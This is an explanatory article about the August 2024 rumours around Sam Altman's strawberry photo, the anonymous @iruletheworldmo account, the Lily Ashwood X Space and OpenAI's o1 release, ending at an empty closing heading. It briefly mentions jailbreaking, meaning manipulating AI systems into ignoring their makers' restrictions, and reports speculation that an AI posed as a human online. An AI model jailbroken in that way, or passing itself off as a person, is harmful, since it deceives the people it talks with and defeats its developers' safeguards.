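# Sam Altman's strawberry photo, the @iruletheworldmo account and the AI rumours of August 2024

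## OpenAI's Strawberry project and Altman's photo of 7 August 2024

On 7 August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted a photo of strawberries on X with the caption "i love summer in the garden". A month earlier, Reuters had reported that OpenAI was working on a secret project code-named Strawberry. Many people who follow AI on X took the photo as a hint that the company was about to release the results, perhaps as GPT-5, the expected successor to GPT-4. In the days that followed, an anonymous account, @iruletheworldmo, drew a large audience with claims about what was coming. Metz (2024) reported in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* that OpenAI released a model on 12 September, known internally as "Strawberry" and publicly as o1.

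### What people were waiting for

ChatGPT runs on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which lets them answer questions, write essays and produce code. OpenAI numbers its main generations of these models, and GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the announcement, in which OpenAI rated the model "human-level" on various professional and academic tests but less capable than people in many real-world situations.

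GPT-4o, which followed in May 2024, improved in a different way. The "o" stands for "omni" because the model takes in any mix of text, audio, images and video. It replies to speech in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person. On English text and code, though, OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) claimed only that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, so people who wanted a more intelligent model were still waiting. Two weeks later, in a notice about a new safety committee, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model" and expected a new level of capabilities from it. The notice gave no name or date, but outsiders already had a name they could use. According to Mashable's *Sam Altman just teased ‘Project Strawberry’ on X* (2024), Altman had earlier called GPT-5 a "significant leap forward".

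By August nearly 17 months had passed since GPT-4, and VentureBeat pointed out that Anthropic, Google and Meta had since released models that equalled or beat OpenAI's on at least some tasks. In Business Insider's *It looks like Sam Altman is dropping hints about OpenAI's next big thing* (2024), Nathaniel Whittemore, who runs an AI training company, said that OpenAI's next big model would settle a dispute between people who thought language models had reached a plateau and people who believed that something much more powerful existed behind the scenes. CryptoRank's *Sam Altman’s tweet raises speculation of a new ChatGPT model* (2024) reported that one X user had predicted in April that a "GPT-4.5 Turbo" would arrive in the summer and that OpenAI would announce GPT-5 in the autumn.

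### From Q* to Strawberry

The belief that OpenAI had a hidden breakthrough goes back to November 2023, when the company's board fired Altman and then took him back within days. The day before the firing, Altman had told a summit in San Francisco that he had recently been "in the room" for a major advance, the fourth in OpenAI's history. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. It named the project as Q*, pronounced "Q-star", which some people at OpenAI thought might be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

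Little evidence supported the alarm. According to one source, Q* could solve mathematical problems at grade-school level. Researchers saw success at mathematics as a sign of real reasoning because a sum has one right answer, whereas a language model can phrase a paragraph in many acceptable ways. But Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. A source said that OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said the message alerted staff to media stories without commenting on their accuracy.

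The July article, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024), had a firmer basis. Its reporters had seen an internal OpenAI document in May and had spoken to a person familiar with the project. They wrote that Strawberry was the new name for Q*. OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead far enough to navigate the internet on their own and reliably, to carry out what the company called "deep research". The document also mentioned "long-horizon tasks", which take a long series of actions over an extended time, and a "computer-using agent" that would act on what the model found. Two other sources described demonstrations earlier in the year of what OpenAI staff told them was Q*. The system answered science and maths questions that commercial models could not.

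Reuters reported less about how Strawberry worked. According to a source, it involved a specialised form of post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a language model after first training it on a very large body of data. They may do this by having people rate the model's answers and by feeding it examples of good and bad ones. Strawberry was also compared with the "Self-Taught Reasoner", or STaR, a Stanford method from 2022 in which a model repeatedly generates its own training data and learns from it. Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that such a method could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, though he had no knowledge of Strawberry itself.

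In its July article, Reuters could not establish how close Strawberry was to a public release, and it did not connect the project with GPT-5. OpenAI's spokesperson did not directly address questions about Strawberry, and instead gave a general statement about research into new capabilities.

### The five levels

In the same week as the Strawberry article, Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving* described a scale that OpenAI had just shown its employees at a company meeting. It divides the road to AGI into five levels, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed from the document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

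1. Chatbots: AI that can hold a conversation in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners: AI with human-level problem-solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions (for several days on a user's behalf, in Bloomberg's account).
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and "on the cusp" of level 2. According to Bloomberg, a level 2 system can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. At the same meeting, the company's leaders demonstrated a research project, built on GPT-4, that they thought showed new human-like reasoning skills. Reuters could not determine whether this project was Strawberry.

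Axios doubted that the scale clarified much, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI itself. That objection seems right, at least for anyone outside the company. Bloomberg's account included no test an outsider could use to tell whether a model had reached level 2, and OpenAI still considered the scale a work in progress. But the scale gave people a short, technical-sounding term, "level 2", for the advance they were waiting for, and @iruletheworldmo was using it within hours of Altman's photo.

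### The photo and its week

Altman posted the picture on a Wednesday morning. It shows five strawberries growing in a pot, four of them ripe, by CryptoRank's count. A user, assuming or joking that an AI had made the image, asked what prompt had produced it. Altman replied that it was a real photo of his garden. He gave no other details, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-5 Upgrade May Be Close As Sam Altman Posts A Mysterious Teaser* (2024).

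On 6 August, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and one of its founders, was taking a sabbatical until the end of the year. John Schulman, another founder, who had helped to launch ChatGPT, was leaving for Anthropic, a direct competitor. Schulman said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI behave as intended and do no harm, and to return to hands-on research. He told colleagues in a note that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment work at OpenAI. Peter Deng, a vice president of consumer products, had also left. Only three of the company's eleven founders remained.

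Observers drew different conclusions from this. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Departures and the “Strawberry” Mystery* quoted the AI researcher Benjamin De Kraker, who asked why prominent people would keep leaving a company on the verge of AGI. Paul Roetzer, the institute's founder, guessed from the same week's events that the next model was finished and only its release date was undecided. Mashable suggested that Altman may have wanted good publicity in a bad week. None of them had evidence about Altman's motives, and the coincidence of dates fits all three explanations about equally well.

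### How strawberries became GPT-5

Users on X quickly linked the photo to Project Strawberry. "What other clues do we need?" asked @kimmonismus, an account that passes on AI news and rumours. Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of the AI company Abacus AI, called the post a "reference to Project Strawberry". VentureBeat quoted both in a report the same day. A reply that Business Insider reported went further and declared, in capital letters, that a summer release was confirmed, but the only basis for this was the word "summer" in Altman's caption.

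Some users read a version number into the count of strawberries in the photo. According to *What is Project Strawberry?* (2024), an explainer from the following day, one user counted five and took them to mean GPT-5. Another, quoted by CryptoRank, counted four and a half-developed one, and took them to mean GPT-4.5, with each berry standing for another month of waiting. It is unclear how seriously either user meant this, but since the same five berries produced two different version numbers, the count was weak evidence for either.

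Some press coverage worked in a similar way. BGR said in its headline that GPT-5 might be "close", and suggested that the ripeness of the fruit might mean an early launch and the word "summer" a summer launch. Its article treated Strawberry as a code name for the next big ChatGPT upgrade, which went beyond anything Reuters had reported. VentureBeat was more careful and wrote that Strawberry might or might not be GPT-5. Mashable stated outright that Altman was teasing Strawberry, but a few paragraphs later told readers to take the strawberries "with a grain of salt". BGR also allowed that Altman might be trolling, but neither reservation appeared in the headlines.

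There were stronger reasons to suspect a deliberate hint than the number of strawberries in the photo. TechRadar's *Everyone thinks this picture of strawberries is teasing a major ChatGPT update* noted that Altman normally posted only about AI, so a garden picture was unusual. Altman also had a history of cryptic posts. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could speak, he tweeted only "Her", the title of a film about a man and a talking AI. Also on 7 August, users noticed an unidentified new model, listed as "anonymous-chatbot", on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers and where OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before its release.

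Altman must also have known what "strawberry" would suggest to his followers four weeks after the Reuters article, so the photo was most likely an intentional allusion to the project. But the press had already written about the project, and an allusion to it would have revealed nothing new about its state. Readers who took the photo as a sign that GPT-5 was imminent were relying on their own assumptions.

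### A post with nothing to check

Altman's caption did not mention a model, an ability or a date. TechRadar called the post "nothing close to an official announcement" and thought it could be a teaser, a joke at the expense of people desperate to try Strawberry, or just a picture of a garden. VentureBeat asked OpenAI about the post but had no answer when it published its report. BGR noted that OpenAI had never confirmed that Strawberry existed. Altman did not respond to the guesses under his post.

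This is usually called vagueposting, which means hinting at important news without stating anything that anyone could check. Merriam-Webster's *vaguepost* (2026) defines the verb as posting "cryptically on social media for engagement or attention", dates it to at least the mid-2010s and includes product launches among its uses. The strawberry photo is a good example in its form and its effect. Whether it fully meets the definition depends on Altman's intention, since a vaguepost has to be vague on purpose, and someone who just liked his garden would have posted the same thing. The ambiguity is useful to the poster because the picture looks like an early announcement if a model appears soon afterwards, and nobody can point to a broken promise if none does.

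### Where the name came from

The project's name also fed speculation because it coincided with a popular joke in the summer of 2024 that chatbots could not count the letter r in "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) reproduced a typical exchange, in which ChatGPT answers two and keeps giving that answer even after the user has spelled out the word and found three. The mistake looks like a failure of reasoning, and Strawberry was a project about reasoning, so it was easy to suppose that OpenAI had named the project after the problem it was meant to fix.

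Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, denied this in a statement that Willison (2024) posted on 13 September, the day after the release of o1. "We just chose a random word," Brown wrote, adding that the match with the joke was, as far as the team knew, a complete coincidence. His account is first-hand and did not add to the project's mystique, which makes it easier to believe.

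## How an anonymous account came to be taken for an insider

Brown's explanation came only in September, and in August people who wanted to know more about Strawberry had little to read. @iruletheworldmo supplied them with a great many posts.

### The account as readers met it

The account displayed three strawberry emojis in place of a name. Its picture showed Joaquin Phoenix in "Her", the film Altman had alluded to in May. TechBriefly (2024) reported that the account had become active on 3 August, four days before the strawberry photo, and had gained more than 14,000 followers in less than a week.

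The posts were short, mostly in lower case, and mixed prophecy with jokes. *The AI-Obsessed Are Driving Themselves Mad* (Herrman, 2024) quoted some of the early ones, including "Q* isn't a project. it's a portal. altman's strawberry is the key." The account also announced that the singularity had arrived, the theoretical point at which AI starts to improve itself and escapes human control. Other posts promoted universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, which Altman also supports. Blaze Media's *Tech’s most mysterious and controversial new account followed me on X* quoted one that read, "jesus would want ubi. fairly sure." On 9 August the account wrote, "i give my best clues when all the cool humans sleep", which invited readers to look for clues and to wonder whether the poster was human.

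Much of this reads as parody, and DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* (2024) described the account as "a kind of AI-focused meme/satire account". But it used the terms Q*, Strawberry and "level two", which were familiar mainly to people who followed OpenAI closely. Blaze Media wrote of the account's "seemingly acute insider knowledge". Yet Reuters and Bloomberg had published all three terms by mid-July, so someone who had read the news could have written these posts without knowing anyone at the company.

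### Altman's reply

Timing made the account more convincing. Reports differ on how soon it posted after Altman's photo, apparently because they refer to different posts. The online version of Herrman's column, Intelligencer's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad*, puts the photo "minutes before" a post telling readers that they were about to "taste agi". Marketing AI Institute wrote that a post about level 2 came "just hours later". Timestamps in Everyday AI's *GPT-5?* fit the second claim, with the photo at 3:29 p.m. on 7 August and Altman's reply to the account at 1:26 a.m. on 8 August (apparently in Universal Time, since the photo went up in the morning in California). The post that Altman answered therefore appeared less than ten hours after the photo. No timestamp supports "minutes", but even a post that soon would have required only that its author had seen the photo.

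According to DailyAI, the post read "welcome to level two. how do you feel? did I make you feel?" Altman answered "amazing tbh", and Everyday AI also quoted that reply from his account. A hopeful reader could take it as the chief executive's confirmation that OpenAI had reached level 2, human-level problem-solving. But the post had asked Altman how he felt, and he could have given the same answer if he simply found the account funny.

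According to Intelligencer, Altman's unsolicited reply made "a plainly absurd scenario" plausible to receptive enthusiasts. Marie Haynes, who works in search engine optimisation and wrote a long blog post about following the account, asked how the head of OpenAI could tolerate it if it was a troll, and whether that would not be "terribly irresponsible". This reasoning was not foolish, since a chief executive normally has good reason to avoid false announcements about the company's products. But Altman had posted the strawberry photo that same day, so joining in with a joke would not have been out of character.

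The account then promoted people with smaller followings. It followed Haynes, reposted her and told its own followers to follow her. It also followed James Poulos, the editor at large of Blaze Media, who mentioned this in the headline of his article. Because Altman had replied to the account, its reposts were valuable, and some of the people who discussed it in public had benefited from its attention.

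### An employee or a machine

Some people thought that an OpenAI insider was using the account to tease a launch, while others thought that an advanced AI was writing the posts. The blog post *allegedly gpt 5 is launching tomorrow* (2024) recorded both theories and added that several people at OpenAI might be running the account together to stir up excitement. TechBriefly suggested that OpenAI might be testing a new model on the public, because the account posted, chatted with other users and kept up with events. Human users of X also do these things.

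Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute also guessed, on the institute's podcast, that the account was "some form of AI". He thought a human was involved somewhere but not managing the account, and he did not know whose model it might be. It is quite possible that a language model wrote some of the posts, since the models on sale in 2024 could easily produce short, cryptic sentences. But that would not have linked the account to OpenAI's unreleased work, because anyone could use those models.

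Having two theories also made the account harder to discredit. Its wilder posts would have been strange from an employee with a job to lose, but they suited an experimental AI. When it talked like an ordinary person, believers could return to the insider theory. The account did little to settle the matter. Everyday AI reported that the account had declined to comment to Bloomberg, and *How Strawberry Man made me question our readiness for the future* (2024), a techUK guest article by another follower, noted that the account claimed to be just an ordinary person.

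### Marie Haynes and the hidden messages

Haynes's blog post shows how all this affected one follower. She wrote it during the episode and later added dated corrections without removing her errors.

At first Haynes thought the posts sounded crazy. After Altman's reply they started to frighten her, and when the account began to promote her, she told herself it had to be a joke. But she still refreshed her feed every few minutes to look for clues. Then someone mentioned zsteg, a program that searches image files for hidden messages. Haynes downloaded some of the AI-generated strawberry pictures the account had posted, ran a tool of this kind on them, and got a result that seemed to include a secret encryption key.

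The result was most likely a false alarm. Such programs extract the least significant bits of each pixel, where small changes are invisible, and guess the file type from the first few bytes. Meaningless data will sometimes match a file type by chance. Haynes did not know what the result meant and stopped there, partly because she had work to do and partly because she thought continuing might be dangerous.

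The account had said that GPT-5 would arrive on 15 August. When it did not, Haynes concluded that the account was a fraud. She changed her mind because of a speaker called Lily Ashwood, who had appeared the same day in an X Space, a live group voice conversation on X. Some listeners thought that Ashwood was an AI. For a short time Haynes believed that Ashwood might be GPT-5 and that the account had been right, even though a missed date is about the clearest evidence against a leaker that followers can get.

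Haynes also looked for a motive. Because Altman had argued for universal basic income and the account posted about it constantly, she decided that the account had manipulated her into spreading the idea. On 17 August she added a note saying that the whole affair, including the promotion of Ashwood as GPT-5, appeared to be "a grift". She wrote that it had made her question her sanity, and she kept the post online as a warning to others.

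Haynes's corrections still assumed a plan behind the posts. In one, she suggested a publicity stunt for Worldcoin, a project Altman founded that uses iris scans to verify that someone is human. In another, she suggested a campaign to turn the public against Worldcoin. She had no direct evidence for either, and someone enjoying the attention would explain the posts just as well.

### Lily Ashwood

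On the evening of 15 August, people gathered in the X Space to talk about GPT-5, which many of them expected at any moment. One listener posted that night that the group had spoken with an AI, possibly "ChatGPT5", that "sounded absolutely real". A Reddit user quoted by Intelligencer thought the conversation had been a live demonstration of GPT-5, and @iruletheworldmo encouraged the idea.

The suspicion had some basis. In August OpenAI was still slowly releasing GPT-4o's voice feature. People in the Space knew that such a voice existed, but few had heard it enough to recognise it.

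Most of the evidence they cited concerned how Ashwood talked. Business Insider's *The Sam Altman stans are having a meltdown. This sounds familiar* (2024) described her speech as stilted. Listeners also pointed to her fluent answers on many subjects and her caginess about others, which would equally fit a well-informed person who did not want to tell strangers about herself. Some heard "suspicious noise-gating" and "unusual spectral frequency patterns" in the audio. Ordinary headsets and calling software use noise gates, which mute the microphone when the speaker pauses. Internet calls also compress the voice, which changes its frequencies.

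The men in the Space tried to expose Ashwood by prompting her as they would a chatbot. According to Haynes, who linked to a recording, they asked for three ways to reduce a carbon footprint. She immediately suggested recycling, protesting and voting, and called her questioner lazy and nihilistic. Her quick list sounded like a chatbot's, but her insults did not, since AI companies train their products to be polite. She also played up to the suspicion, calling herself "the most sophisticated chatbot" and saying, on whether AI should decide who gets a job, that her algorithms were "not that refined". These remarks would have sounded like jokes to anyone who had not already made up their mind.

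People also took her name as a clue. The letters "ilya" run across the join between "Lily" and "Ashwood", and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, had recently left to start a company focused on AI safety. But every Lily whose surname begins with A has the same four letters in her name. Even a deliberate reference would have been to a man who no longer worked at OpenAI.

The most respectable piece of evidence was an academic paper, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), which came out on the same day as the X Space. It warned that AI was becoming hard to tell apart from people online, and proposed a digital credential that would let people show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one. The holder would use a different pseudonym on each service, so that neither the issuer nor the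 services could trace what that person did online. Haynes wrote that when she read the paper "suddenly everything made sense". Everyday AI found the timing "weird" and asked whether OpenAI was running a secret social experiment, though it acknowledged that Ashwood could be a human imitating an AI.

Only three of the paper's 32 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, although Haynes and techUK both described it as a paper that OpenAI had published. The rest came from Microsoft, Oxford, MIT and about 20 other organisations, or worked independently. A paper with that many authors takes a long time to prepare, and it would have been very hard to schedule around one conversation on X. It built on research into anonymous credentials that began in the 1980s. Adler and colleagues were making a proposal to policymakers and engineers, and they did not mention a secret trial in their summary. Their warning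 about sockpuppets, accounts that pose as people who do not exist, concerned online deception in general, but Haynes applied it to the strawberry account.

Ashwood's own answers did not settle whether she was an AI. A guest author for techUK who was listening wrote that Ashwood became insistent that she was human. When someone challenged her to prove it, she said she was standing in her kitchen and banged a cup on the counter. The author wondered whether an AI might have been designed to make such a noise. The techUK article repeats some wording from Haynes's post, so it is not fully independent, but the scene with the cup does not appear in that post. Ashwood later released a video making fun of the episode, and Intelligencer reported that some observers took the video as further evidence that she was an AI.

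Haynes also wrote that Ashwood and @iruletheworldmo had together promoted the story that she was an AI. Both played along with it in public, but that does not show that they had planned it. Ashwood declined to comment to Intelligencer.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous account with a large following, was among those who took the idea seriously and briefly believed that Ashwood might be an AI, according to Intelligencer. Pliny was known for jailbreaking AI systems, which means manipulating them into ignoring their makers' restrictions or revealing how they work, and had received a bitcoin grant from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Followers trusted Pliny's judgement of what AI could do.

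Pliny had far more practical experience with language models than most people in these conversations. But skill at bypassing a model's restrictions does not make someone an expert at identifying synthetic voices, and followers who accepted the belief on Pliny's authority had no better evidence than before.

Afterwards Pliny described the experience as psychologically taxing and held a debriefing with followers, some of whom were angry about what Pliny had led, or at least allowed, them to believe. Within days of guessing wrong about OpenAI's hidden reasons, Pliny speculated about them again, wondering whether the company had slowed its releases because advanced voice AI could "induce psychosis". Pliny predicted that doctors would document a first case by December, but several followers replied that such cases had already happened.

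### The loss of trust

The release dates the account gave kept passing without a release, and its audience began to turn on it. The moderators of r/singularity, a Reddit community about the prospect of runaway AI progress, banned any mention of it. Some OpenAI employees posted messages asking people, in Intelligencer's paraphrase, to calm down. By 27 August Business Insider was reporting that the account's pose as an OpenAI insider had turned out to be "totally untrue", although it did not say who had established this or how.

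Some people remained fascinated by the account after trust in it had faded. On 2 September, techUK's guest author believed that a human ran the account but still asked whether it might be GPT-5, or even Sutskever, and planned to join the next X Space with Ashwood. No public evidence shows that whoever ran @iruletheworldmo had any access to OpenAI's staff, documents or unreleased models.

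## Which claims came true

Anyone with real access to OpenAI should have got at least a few things right before the press reported them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists changes to the company's models by date, which makes it possible to check whether @iruletheworldmo did. A claim is good evidence of access only if it was specific enough to be proved wrong, was not already public, and came true by the date given.

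Some of the account's posts survive as quotations in articles from that August. The blog I Like Kill Nerds listed several of its predictions in the week when the account said GPT-5 would launch. Eliaçık (2024) embedded other posts in *GPT-4o Large?*, an article for the technology site Dataconomy. The remaining claims in the table were common speculation, which newsletters such as The Rundown AI passed on.

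| Claim | Source | Date made (2024) | Specific enough to be wrong? | Already public? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would arrive "tonight" | The account, in Intelligencer | Early August | Yes | No | Did not happen |
| The singularity was already here | The account, in Intelligencer | Early August | No | No | Nothing to check |
| "Level two" had arrived | The account, in Eliaçık | 7 August | Barely | Largely, through Bloomberg | No release that day; o1-preview came 36 days after the photo |
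| "GPT-4o Large" was coming | The account, in Eliaçık | By 12 August | Partly | An updated GPT-4o was already in ChatGPT | The update was real; the name has no OpenAI source |
| "sus-column-r", an unnamed test model, was a tiny OpenAI model | The account, in I Like Kill Nerds | By mid-August | Yes | No | False: it was Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI |
| GPT-5 would arrive on 15 August | The account, in Haynes | By mid-August | Yes | No | GPT-5 came 357 days later |
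| GPT-5 would cost $1,000 a month at first | The account, in I Like Kill Nerds | By mid-August | Yes | No | False: free users got it too |
| Strawberry was real and concerned reasoning | Many people, including Everyday AI | August | Yes | Yes, through Reuters | True |
| Strawberry was GPT-5 | Users of X and some headlines | August | Yes | No | False: it was o1 |
| Strawberry would browse the web alone | Everyday AI | 16 August | Yes | Yes, through Reuters | Not at release; later products did |
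| "anonymous-chatbot" was Q* | Rumours in The Rundown AI | August | Yes | No | False: it was an updated GPT-4o |

### AGI overnight

The account's biggest promise, and the one with the shortest deadline, came in early August, when its posts about AGI and the singularity ended with "Tonight, we evolve." OpenAI released nothing that month that met its own definition of AGI. Five months later, a rumour that the company had secretly reached AGI went viral on X. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman tried to calm the excitement.

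The claim about the singularity is harder to judge because no particular event would confirm or refute it. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Altman had come to believe by July 2026 that it had arrived. A follower could therefore argue that the account was right but two years early. That argument can't be disproved, which is a good reason to give the account no credit for the post.

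"Level two" was the best of these claims. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI could be about to drop Project Strawberry in huge ChatGPT upgrade* (2024) equated Strawberry with level 2 of OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models five weeks later. But Bloomberg had reported in July that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to reaching that level, so the account could have made the claim just by repeating the news with more confidence.

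### GPT-5 in mid-August

The GPT-5 prediction is the clearest test because it named a product and a day, though it changed several times within about a week. According to I Like Kill Nerds, the account first said GPT-5 was ready and its release depended on safety and on what Google did next. Then it said the coming model would not quite be GPT-5. Later it said GPT-5 would arrive "tomorrow", and finally on Thursday. The Thursday of that week was 15 August, the date Haynes also gives.

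OpenAI released no new model that day. The next entry in OpenAI's log after 12 August is another update to GPT-4o, on 3 September. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet*. That was 357 days after the account's date and, by coincidence, a year to the day after the strawberry photo. The account was also wrong about the price, since OpenAI offered GPT-5 on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one.

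A delay of almost a year is too long to explain as a real insider passing on, in good faith, a date that the company later abandoned, though a delay of a few weeks would fit. Public information also suggested that an early launch was unlikely. OpenAI had written in late May that it had only recently begun to train its next frontier model, and companies usually test such a model for months after training ends. Everyday AI made a better forecast on 16 August without claiming any sources. It did not expect GPT-5 soon, reasoning that OpenAI's newest GPT-4o was already the best model available and the company had no need to hurry.

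### "GPT-4o Large"

Believers could most plausibly count the account's posts of 12 August as a success. It posted "tommorow. 10am." and added that "the hammer will be there." TechBriefly (2024) took this to mean 10 a.m. Pacific time on 13 August and connected it with a model the account had been calling GPT-4o Large. ChatGPT's official X account announced on 12 August that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week". Eliaçık presented the announcement as confirmation, under the line "Strawberry told us".

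OpenAI described the model much more modestly. In its release notes, it mentioned "bug fixes and performance improvements" and an update that ChatGPT users tended to prefer, and added: "It's not a new frontier-class model." The company repeated the point on X (quoted in Digital Trends, 2024). OpenAI could not say exactly how the answers differed because it had no good way to measure small changes in a model's behaviour. The Decoder concluded that the notes put an end to rumours that a frontier model was being tested.

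A version for developers, called chatgpt-4o-latest, followed within a day or two. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's new chatgpt-4o-latest model* (2024), the name always refers to whichever GPT-4o is current in ChatGPT. Eliaçık and TechBriefly wrote that OpenAI had "officially renamed" GPT-4o Large to ChatGPT-4o Latest, but neither cited a statement in which OpenAI used the name GPT-4o Large. Eliaçık's article is unreliable on other points too. It described the "Large" model as a streamlined one that needed less computing power, and said readers could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which OpenAI has never offered for GPT-4o.

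The account was right that a new version of GPT-4o existed, but by 12 August people had been using it for days. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024) mentioned that the site's own writers had noticed the change. The account didn't need a source to choose 13 August either, because Google was holding a product launch that day and anyone could have guessed that OpenAI would want to compete for attention.

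### The anonymous chatbot

The unnamed model in Chatbot Arena turned out to be the same update. The Rundown AI had reported that it seemed to beat GPT-4o at advanced reasoning in early tests, and asked whether OpenAI was launching Q*. On 14 August, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, said in a statement that Tom's Guide reproduced that OpenAI's "ChatGPT-4o (20240808)" had spent the past week on the site under the name "anonymous-chatbot" and collected over 11,000 votes.

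The model took first place from Google's Gemini with a score of 1314, a lead of 17 points. As with chess ratings, the difference between two Arena scores gives the expected share of wins. A 17-point lead means that users would prefer the leader's answer about 52% of the time, and the new model's gain of just over 30 points in coding corresponds to about 54%. Both improvements are real, but too small for users to notice in a single conversation.

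An Arena score was also a poor way to recognise Strawberry. In the September 2024 table that the software company Klu preserves in *What is the LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard?*, the actual Strawberry model, o1-preview, has 1355 points, only 20 more than that month's version of ChatGPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. Many of the questions people ask on such a site need little reasoning, so long thought does not help much with them.

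### What Strawberry became

OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, 36 days after Altman's photo. OpenAI described them as models that "spend more time thinking before they respond". At first only paying ChatGPT users had access, with a limit of 30 messages a week for o1-preview. OpenAI reported at launch that its reasoning model solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while GPT-4o solved 13%. OpenAI got the 83% score by using a stronger version than o1-preview and taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

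Strawberry was real and concerned reasoning. It was not GPT-5, which came almost eleven months after o1-preview. The people who equated the two were not entirely wrong, since GPT-5 combined quick answers with longer reasoning in one system and drew on earlier models. But they expected a single launch in the summer of 2024, and OpenAI took another year to release that system.

Strawberry's supposed ability to browse the web on its own arrived later than its reasoning. The first models did not search the web. On 31 January 2025 OpenAI connected search to a later reasoning model, o3-mini, and called the result "an early prototype". Deep research, which searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report with sources, reached ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. Reuters had printed the phrase "deep research" in July 2024. OpenAI released deep research models for developers on 24 June 2025, and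 Willison dates ChatGPT agent, a feature that operates a web browser for the user, to July 2025. Reuters was therefore right about OpenAI's ambitions, but readers who expected the first Strawberry model to achieve all of them were wrong.

### Why repeating Reuters proves nothing

All the true claims about Strawberry in the table had already appeared in the July Reuters article, so someone without inside knowledge could have made them.

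Such a claim, even when true, is weak evidence that an account belongs to an insider. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that it does. An insider would certainly say that Strawberry is about reasoning, and nine out of ten impostors would say it too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, then gives 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 11%.

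A prediction of an unpublished release date is much more informative. If an insider would name the right day half the time and a guesser one time in fifty, a correct date raises the probability that the account belongs to an insider from 10% to about 74%, while a wrong date lowers it to about 5%. One miss is not conclusive, since even this insider would be wrong half the time, but the strawberry account missed repeatedly and had no comparable successes.

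Reporting by The Information, a technology news site, was better evidence. According to the newsletter *OpenAI's next big moves*, the site reported that OpenAI was preparing to launch Strawberry in the autumn and that the model would reason better than GPT-4o but take longer to answer. Shortly before the release, according to Windows Central (2024), The Information narrowed the date to the next two weeks and added that the model might handle only text at first. o1-preview matched these details, which were new and specific enough that the release could have proved them wrong.

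### The account in June 2026

The account was still predicting release dates two years after its failed predictions of 2024, and by June 2026 it had about 105,000 followers. On 10 June 2026, it said that a cheap rival to Claude Fable, a leading Anthropic model, was due the next day and that anyone would be able to use it without special approval.

OpenAI was the obvious candidate, but it released no new model on 11 June. Its notes for that day listed updates to Codex, its coding tool, including a way to save up usage-limit resets, a developer mode for the browser and new Mac icons. The day before, OpenAI had simplified the menu for choosing a model, and the day after, it retired GPT-5.2.

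GPT-5.6 appeared on 26 June, 15 days later than the account had predicted, and only as a limited preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI restricted the preview to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) gave Thursday 9 July as the date for public access, four weeks after the predicted date. Even then, only paying users could use Sol in ChatGPT.

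The rest of the prediction was more accurate. The blogger ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release* described GPT-5.6 as OpenAI's answer to Fable 5. Sol cost developers $5 per million tokens of input and $30 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text), the same as GPT-5.5, while Terra cost half as much. A generous reader could say the account predicted a cheaper competitor but got the day wrong.

Anyone could have predicted another OpenAI model before long. OpenAI released six numbered successors between the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and the preview of GPT-5.6, or about one every eight weeks, and nearly seven weeks had passed since developers got GPT-5.5. Predicting the date and the open access required inside knowledge, and the account got both wrong for OpenAI's releases.

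## What commentators concluded about hype and vagueposting

Some commentators blamed OpenAI's publicity for the fact that so many people had listened to the account, and others blamed the habits of online fans. The account's record explains only why people later stopped trusting it. Commentators also tended to conflate separate questions. Altman may have meant the photo as a hint without meaning to endorse the account, and neither intention would show that OpenAI gained anything.

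### Hype as a strategy

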